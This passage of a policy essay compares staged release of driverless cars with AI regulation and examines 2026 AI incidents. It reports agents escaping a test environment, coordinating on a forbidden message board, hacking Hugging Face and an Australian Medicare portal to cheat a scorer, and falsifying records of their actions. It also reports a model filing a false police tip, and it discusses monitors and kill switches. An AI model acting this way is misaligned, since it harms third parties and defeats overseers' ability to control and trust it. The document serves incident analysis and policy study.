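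The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Under many policies, a company could change its pace to push the regulator into revising the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case outcome, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon.

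The guarantee protects only against the regulator's ignorance about the company. The regulator still has to start with an estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, and if that estimate is much too low, the limit will be too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled and can stop it at the limit. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

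They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. What people have learned is a better reason than the lack of harm, because three years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 63 percent, by the same calculation as for ten years.

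Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time frontier AI might need. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk of catastrophe from the final model would be about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if a developer put all its computing power into safety. A country that fears being overtaken by a rival might allow 30 months for all of development, a year more than it would take at full speed. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

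Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's other inputs are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. One is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI is developed at full speed, which many experts would reject. The model is most useful as a warning that a promise to limit both risk and delay may be impossible to keep.

| Model | What produces information | Can people reverse a release? | Recommended policy |
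|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | In some industries | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous uses last |
| Gans | Use | Considers both cases | Adopt quickly if reversible, often partially if not |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A test on some users | Yes | Test if uncertain, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | Limit growth and adjust the limit to the evidence |

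### RAND's case for releasing self-driving cars early

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with enough accidents to check such reasoning. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study by the research institute's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of how safe the cars should be before people can buy them. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Like Gans, they assumed that use produces information. The software learns from the miles it drives, so a larger fleet should improve faster.

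Kalra and Groves estimated yearly road deaths in 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much people drive. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future, and in most it also did so in the short run. RAND illustrates the difference with two of them:

| | Released when 10 percent safer | Released when nearly perfect |
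|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90 percent safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Years until they drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Hardly any of this benefit comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had driven 1 percent of the miles and been 10 percent safer, they would have saved about 37 lives that year. If they had been 90 percent safer, they would have saved about 333. The case for releasing the cars early therefore depends on how much sooner early release makes them very safe and common.

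The model cannot settle that question. It does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve, because users supply those assumptions (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The 500 futures show that the conclusion holds under many combinations of assumptions, but they are not 500 pieces of evidence for it.

The study was also more cautious than its title. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes its suggestion that "a middle ground" might save the most lives overall, since people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people. Kalra worried that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the study.)

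### What driverless cars have shown so far

The most useful data come from taxis, not from the private cars in RAND's scenarios. By June 2026, Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
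|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The improvement is greatest for the most dangerous crashes, such as side collisions at junctions. Rear-end crashes are usually milder, and a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

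With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, assuming the human rate is exact. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier study of 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. The cars may have improved since then, but both results are based on so few crashes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

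Waymo itself published the comparison, but it took the crashes from reports that the government requires, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. The comparison raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the third or so that people do not report to the police. This correction is debatable, but without it the reduction is still about 74 percent. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the five areas get little snow. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. That is the right comparison for the effect on road casualties, but a sober person in a new car is safer than the average driver.

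Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to measure the effect on deaths separately. The American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would mean about three deaths over the distance they have driven. Even a fleet with that average death rate would have about a one in twenty chance of recording none.

RAND's researchers had asked how anyone would know that a car had passed a safety threshold. A rough answer is that the difference from human drivers should be at least twice what chance typically produces. If human drivers would have n crashes over some distance, chance typically changes that number by √n. A fleet that is safer by a fraction g has gn fewer crashes, so:

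gn ≥ 2√n, which means n ≥ 4/g²

Confirming that self-driving cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers requires driving them over a distance in which human drivers would have 400 crashes. If the cars are 50 percent safer, a distance in which human drivers would have 16 crashes is enough.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles to confirm 10 percent safer | Miles to confirm 50 percent safer |
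|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 106 million | 4 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 1.9 billion | 76 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 36 billion | 1.5 billion |

A regulator could not have applied RAND's 10 percent rule to deaths before release, because the test would require driving more than 130 times as far as Waymo has so far. But a small fleet can show a large improvement in injuries fairly soon. A hundred taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 4 million miles in about ten months.

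The results weaken one of RAND's main assumptions. According to the passages in Canadian Underwriter, RAND expected that large safety gains before deployment might be difficult and take a long time. Waymo reached a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year. It had to drive on real streets to do this, but it didn't need a mass market. If other companies can do the same, a strict standard would delay the cars by much less than 20 years, and waiting would lead to far fewer deaths than RAND calculated.

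RAND's other main point has become stronger. If the cars are already this much safer, each year that people keep driving themselves leads to avoidable deaths. This is a good argument for letting proven fleets grow quickly, but not for releasing cars that are barely better than a human driver.

### Crash reports, recalls and suspended permits

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, including many too minor for a police report. Companies must recall faulty software just as they recall faulty parts, and states can withdraw their permission to operate.

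California used that power in 2023. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and later agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

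The case shows that a reactive regime can work quickly when one injury is enough to trigger it and officials can stop the whole fleet, but also that it depends on honest reports. The backlash Kalra feared did happen, but it ended one company, not the industry. eWeek reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

A fleet that shares software can repeat a mistake quickly. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, because their software wrongly predicted how it would move. But shared software also allowed Waymo to correct every car within about a month, whereas ordinary recalls miss about a third of the vehicles.

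Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars had not injured any children, but driving past the buses was already reason enough to correct the software.

### A proposal to regulate driverless cars like aircraft

Some safety campaigners want stricter controls before release. In 2026, Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* described a plan by Families for Safe Streets, an organisation that supports crash victims. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, argues that being safer than human drivers is far too low a standard, because human drivers kill about 40,000 Americans a year. Commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile. Conner attributes this to rules that require independent approval before an aircraft carries passengers,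 whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles.

Under the plan, a driverless car would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across the conditions in which it may operate, and no less safe than them in any one condition. A company would start with simulations, then run a limited service under supervision, and expand fully only after meeting the standard. Regulators could suspend it for repeated traffic violations as well as for crashes. An industry fund would compensate victims up to a fixed amount without requiring them to prove fault.

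Ten times safer is the same as RAND's 90 percent threshold, and RAND said that waiting for it would lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. Whether that threshold would delay deployment today depends on which crashes regulators count. By Waymo's figures, its cars are about 19 times safer for serious crashes but only five to six times safer for injuries overall. A rule based on all injuries would therefore hold back a fleet that prevents most serious crashes. Under Vision Zero, serious crashes would be the better measure.

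The requirement to be no worse in any condition is sensible, since a good record in sunshine could otherwise hide a bad one in snow. But it is hard to check. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about two. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would match that record about one time in seven. For new conditions, regulators would need other evidence, such as simulations and data on less serious crashes.

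The comparison with aviation also has limits. Airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes, and the Boeing 737 MAX received official approval before its fatal accidents. The useful part of the plan is its combination of a test before release, gradual expansion and the power to stop.

### Why staged release works better for crashes than for catastrophes

A regulator who lets a driverless fleet grow in stages is applying a rule much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. Their assumptions are realistic here because officials can count the cars, learn from the crash reports, and enforce the limit through permits. Officials can also take the cars off the road again, which the model rules out.

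A smaller fleet also does less harm, since a hundred cars will injure roughly a hundredth as many people as ten thousand. Even if a faulty update or a hacker made every car crash at once, the size of the fleet would limit the damage. The first hundred cars also provide a good deal of evidence about how the next thousand will perform, because they do the same work on the same streets.

For catastrophic harms from AI, a small release may not limit the damage. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs only one malicious user. A model that could escape its developer's control might do so during testing, before it had any customers at all. In the two-period example, the pilot is worth running only if it keeps the loss below 99, or about half of the full 200:

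0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 99 = 0

A small release may also fail to reveal the danger. A few hundred trusted testers are unlikely to include a terrorist, and a model might behave well until it has more power or believes that nobody is checking. Suppose that the pilot does limit the harm to a tenth but misses the danger half the time, and that people release the technology fully after a pilot with no sign of trouble. Its value then falls from 7.9 to below zero:

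0.9 × 11 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = −1.1

The same AI model can pose both kinds of risk. Releasing it to a few users first is a good way to find out how often it gives bad medical advice, because mistakes are common and each does limited harm. Guarding against a catastrophe requires limits before release too, on how capable a model a company may train or run. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results cover development as well as deployment. A regulator can count taxis on a public street, but to enforce such limits on AI it would have to know what a company is doing inside its own data centres and judge the danger from tests and near misses.

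## What companies and regulators learned from recent AI incidents

Regulators depend largely on company reports to learn from failures inside data centres. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems or sent them false information. The models were being tested or used internally at the time, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. The incidents therefore show how well companies and regulators under a reactive regime can learn from AI failures while the failures are still small.

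### What companies must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report some failures. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions and deadlines:

| Law | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
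| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version covered only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage.

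California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the only trigger in the European and Californian laws that clearly works without confirmed harm. But it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

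Gomez and colleagues attribute the emphasis on harm to gaps in the definitions. Legislators tend to write thresholds for things with an agreed meaning, such as death or property damage, and there is no agreed measure of how close an AI system came to causing a disaster. Requiring reports only when harm has occurred also keeps their number manageable.

The drawback is that a developer may see the dangerous event but never the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, any attack using those weights will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. Gomez and colleagues would require an immediate report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. Similarly, governments must already report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

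International aviation rules call for investigating near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as evidence about risk. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Regulators therefore lack the data they need to estimate the risk of disasters that have not happened yet.

A good near-miss rule is hard to write, however. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria, including one for near misses, and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert. But the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the team had included as a near miss, and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning.

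The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. European rules address a similar problem in banking by requiring banks to add up computer failures that share a cause. For harms with no clear beginning, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators watch for an abnormal change in the rate, much as road authorities watch yearly injury figures.

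### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

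The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

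OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned other agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, investigators found stolen Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Several warnings had come earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

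The early July repair was a familiar kind of reactive safeguard. It dealt with the faults that had already caused trouble but did little about agents that kept looking for other faults. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time.

A duty to report near misses might have helped. If a 15-day deadline had applied to what the team saw around 26 May, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. But somebody would first have had to recognise the event as serious, and a regulator would have had to know what to do with the report.

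It is also unclear whether California's deception clause would cover the attack. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

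### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get restricted data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

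OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Australia, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

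Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That story dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the documents. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion either.

Anthropic's incident was less serious technically, but it involved a murder case. Anderson (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the company had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved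 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's reply that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

The table counts the days from the start of each incident:

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew by | Day 9 | Day 54 | Day 81 |
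| Developer told those affected | Day 9 | Day 83 | Day 81 |
| Public learned of the AI's role | Day 10 | Day 97 | Day 83 |
| Early practical response | Test blocked, day 9 | Portal closed by day 97 | Test internet access suspended by day 83 |

The Hugging Face case moved fastest partly because the victim had noticed the attack and kept evidence that investigators could match with OpenAI's. In the other two cases, the people affected had apparently noticed nothing, so discovery depended on the developer searching its own records. OpenAI's search probably resulted from the Hugging Face investigation. If so, one incident helped reveal another, which is how a reactive regime should work.

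Legal deadlines would have removed only part of these delays. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia after recording the breach, almost twice the usual 15-day limit. But it had already taken up to 54 days to find the breach, and a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened that time. A company that looks less carefully for incidents may even have less to report.

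Most of the triggers would probably not have covered the Medicare breach or the false tip anyway, because neither caused serious harm. The same is true of an episode that OpenAI at first kept quiet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

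The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* examines whether Europe's code of practice for AI developers would have required a report of the incident. The code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and other serious harm within fifteen, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. Reports also go to officials rather than the public, so other developers might not learn from them.

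### What changed afterwards

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. An AI developer can change its own practice within a day, whereas American drivers waited years for stability control.

Agents also act much faster than cars wear out or drivers change their habits. They began using the new message board on 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face three days later. A response on the ninth day was quick for a safety regulator but too late to prevent the attack.

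OpenAI's new monitors therefore examine agents' written reasoning and actions as they work. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the designers had already studied the incident they tested it against, and staff had received real alerts in June and July without permanently stopping the agents.

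In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted, including a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also removed live internet access from frontier training.

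A model got onto the internet again two months after the Hugging Face attack, so the first repairs were not enough. But this time the company paused its most important work in September over limited access, without waiting for a break-in elsewhere.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a much broader measure than blocking one police website (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The suspension should prevent many kinds of accident in testing, but it also makes tests less like real use, and the model may still have the underlying tendency when a customer connects it to the web.

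Governments have moved more slowly. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Its inquiry will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Fifteen US states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

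The lawsuit gives developers a reason to take precautions, but it may also discourage them from recording near misses. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and a plaintiff can use such an admission to argue that the attack was foreseeable. This is why aviation investigators avoid assigning blame. Legislators could protect prompt near-miss reports from use in court while leaving companies liable for harm, although a company might then report a problem mainly to protect itself.

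### Who investigates

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission for almost everything in their investigation, whereas Swedish crash investigators don't need a carmaker's permission to study a road death. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The company limited the investigation mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published findings.

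METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text. It also acknowledges worrying that harsh treatment might stop companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident. To prevent a repeat, it would probably help most to know why staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, but the public has only OpenAI's account.

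Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticised these limits when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One called for investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents, required by law if necessary. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete, and that the result was much better than the company's account alone.

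The investigation also faced a problem that crash investigators don't have. The records were so long that METR relied on AI models to read them, mainly one that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no sign that this was intentional, but investigators who cannot check most of the evidence themselves have to trust the AI's summaries.

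The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all incidents of this kind and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The proposal resembles Sweden's studies of fatal crashes, except that an AI investigation could begin before anyone has died.

### Does a warning shot slow the race?

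OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare breach "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". Both incidents exposed particular weaknesses, and OpenAI changed how it tests and monitors its models in response. But many people who hope for a warning shot expect it to also bring slower development or stricter rules.

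*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that a shock will change little unless institutions have agreed in advance how to respond. It proposes a public registry of possible emergencies, in which developers, cloud companies and governments would each file plans stating what they would do and when. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Nobody has tried this for AI, but the Medicare case supports agreeing on a response in advance, since an agreed contact and a rule on whom to inform would have saved days with very little effort.

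Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (draft of May 2026), doubts that a shock would slow the race at all. In Tan's model, two rivals compete to release an extremely powerful AI system. The first to do so takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer equally if it is not. Suppose that the prize is worth 50, release costs 10, there is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, and a disaster would cost each rival 500:

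release first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −70

let the rival release first: −0.2 × 500 = −100

Releasing is expected to do harm, but each rival still prefers to be first. Now suppose that a warning shot convinces both that a disaster would cost 1,000:

release first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −170

let the rival release first: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

The disaster lowers both results by the same amount, so the advantage of going first is still 30. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which rivals release at an expected loss. This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

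A warning shot can speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer. If a company puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 78, the warning shot raises the advantage of going first from 40 to 50. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified their work this way.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one company holds back, the other will release an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back too, with probability q, and that both then get zero. Holding back is now worth −100 × (1 − q) before the warning shot and −200 × (1 − q) after it. The company prefers to release first only if:

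before the warning shot: q < 0.30

after the warning shot: q < 0.15

After the warning shot, the size of the disaster matters again, and a 20 percent chance that the rival will also wait is enough to make waiting better. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study that reached a similar conclusion about rivals who can still choose to cooperate, but argues that once a race is under way, each rival has to assume the other will keep going.

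OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this assumption, since the company stopped important work even though its competitors might continue theirs. Each pause lasted about two weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a year's lead.

Tan also assumes that developers learn to make AI safe at a fixed speed. A warning shot can speed up that learning by exposing a fault. If a warning shot raised the chance of a safe system from 80 to 90 percent, the rivals would still race, but the expected loss from a disaster would fall by half. This is the most realistic benefit of the 2026 incidents, if their lessons apply to more capable models.

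The assumption that the winner takes everything is harder to test. Several companies sell frontier models today, and no company has driven the others out by being first with a new ability. But today's market is weak evidence about the future system that concerns Tan, which would give its owner overwhelming economic and military power.

In Tan's account, a warning shot can slow the race if it leads governments to change what the companies stand to gain or lose. One way is to have the companies share the prize. In the example with a loss of 500, the company that comes second would need about 48 percent of the prize to remove the pressure to release too early. It is hard to imagine rivals accepting that split.

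The other way is to penalize the company that releases an unsafe system but not its rival. In the example, the company would have a 20 percent chance of paying the penalty, so a penalty of 150 would cancel its advantage of 30. To make companies wait until release benefits the two rivals taken together, the penalty would have to be 1,000, twice the loss to each. Tan accepts that nobody could cover twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still help.

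California's lawsuit is a modest step in this direction, since it threatens OpenAI with a cost its competitors would not share. But a court can impose such a cost only if the company and the court survive the failure. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money before releasing a system and lose it if they release without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows.

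## Limiting the damage a failing AI system can do

A deposit or a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful, but engineers still need guidance on what to build. Road engineers get that guidance from the Safe System. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that models, like drivers, will sometimes fail, and to limit the damage in advance. Some of this comparison comes from published work, but much of it is inference.

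| Safe System principle | Counterpart for AI | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People will make mistakes | Models, users and developers will all fail sometimes | Inference, though system safety engineering has a similar principle |
| Crash energy must stay within injury tolerance | Limits on what a failing system can reach, how fast it acts and how many copies run | Inference |
| System designers bear the ultimate responsibility | Duties on developers and deployers that grow as users lose control | A policy brief that draws on British law for automated vehicles |
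| Officials track conditions that precede deaths | Developers track failures of control that precede harm | Inference |

### Models and users will both fail

*Vision Zero for system designers*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), cites Scandinavian research which found that if every road user followed the rules, deaths would fall by only about half and injuries by 30 percent. An AI company's terms of use would likewise fail to prevent some harm even if every user followed them. Nobody is known to have asked OpenAI's agent to break into the Australian Medicare portal, so a rule for users would not have stopped it.

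AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Htin, an AI governance lawyer, describes this as regulators' instinctive response to opaque systems, with somebody stepping in to correct the machine's errors and take responsibility. A Safe System designer would expect the overseer to fail too, and would prefer what Aarts calls "inherently safe design".

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that removing the driver from a car shifts human error to the people who write its software, whose mistakes can stay hidden for longer. The article lists four crashes between 2021 and 2023 that it blames on faulty software, including one in which a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of a bus. OpenAI's research model got onto the internet in September through a similar hidden mistake in how staff had configured the network.

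### A reliable model in an unsafe system

System safety engineering is the discipline of finding and controlling hazards in a system, from its design to its daily use. It developed around software in fields such as aviation, and the engineer Nancy Leveson is one of its pioneers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, the first being that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

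A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it stays out of hazards, which Leveson defines as conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Safety doesn't always require reliable components. On Swedish roads with cable barriers, drivers went on making mistakes, but far fewer of them died.

Predictive policing shows that reliability isn't sufficient either. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one gets 60 percent of the patrols and therefore 60 percent of the arrests. A model trained on those arrests will recommend sending 60 percent of the patrols there again. The next year's arrests will match its forecast, so the model will pass accuracy tests while the police keep treating one district unfairly. Dobbe points out that engineers can adjust the model's outputs to look fairer, but officers will still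 make more arrests in heavily policed areas, and the model will then be trained on those arrests.

Dobbe's road example is a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 while its Autopilot feature was steering. A truck crossed the highway, the car didn't brake, and the driver died. In its first statement, Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay engaged. American investigators found that the design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was never built to recognise a truck crossing its path. Dobbe would either make the car detect such trucks or restrict the feature to situations where missing one could not cause a crash. The second option closely resembles the Swedish rule that allows high speed limits only on roads whose design rules out side and head-on collisions.

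Leveson also lists four things that anyone controlling a process must have: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process works. Dobbe uses them to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk scores. Officials had the power to act, but they acted on illegitimate data, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation does to a family. Some families lost their homes. A more accurate algorithm would have led to fewer false accusations, but it would not have given the people still wrongly accused a quick way to clear their names.

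Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". Engineers normally find hazards by studying a particular use, and nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. This is a strong objection to any claim that a model is safe in itself, but some properties of an AI system, such as free access to other organisations' computers, are dangerous in almost any use. Similarly, road engineers know that a car at 100 km/h carries a dangerous amount of energy without knowing where or why each driver is travelling.

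### Limiting reach, speed and copies

The nearest thing to crash energy in AI is probably the number of harmful actions a system can take before somebody stops it:

actions before the halt = copies × actions per second × seconds until the halt

In November 2026 OpenAI described measures to halt a failing system sooner and restrict what a model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If a model gets online anyway, monitors alert the security staff and automatically pause the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company can also stop all of a job's output centrally. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this takes no more than 35 seconds from the decision, and output also stops if the control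 system breaks down. Railway engineers call this failing safe, meaning that a broken signal should stop the trains.

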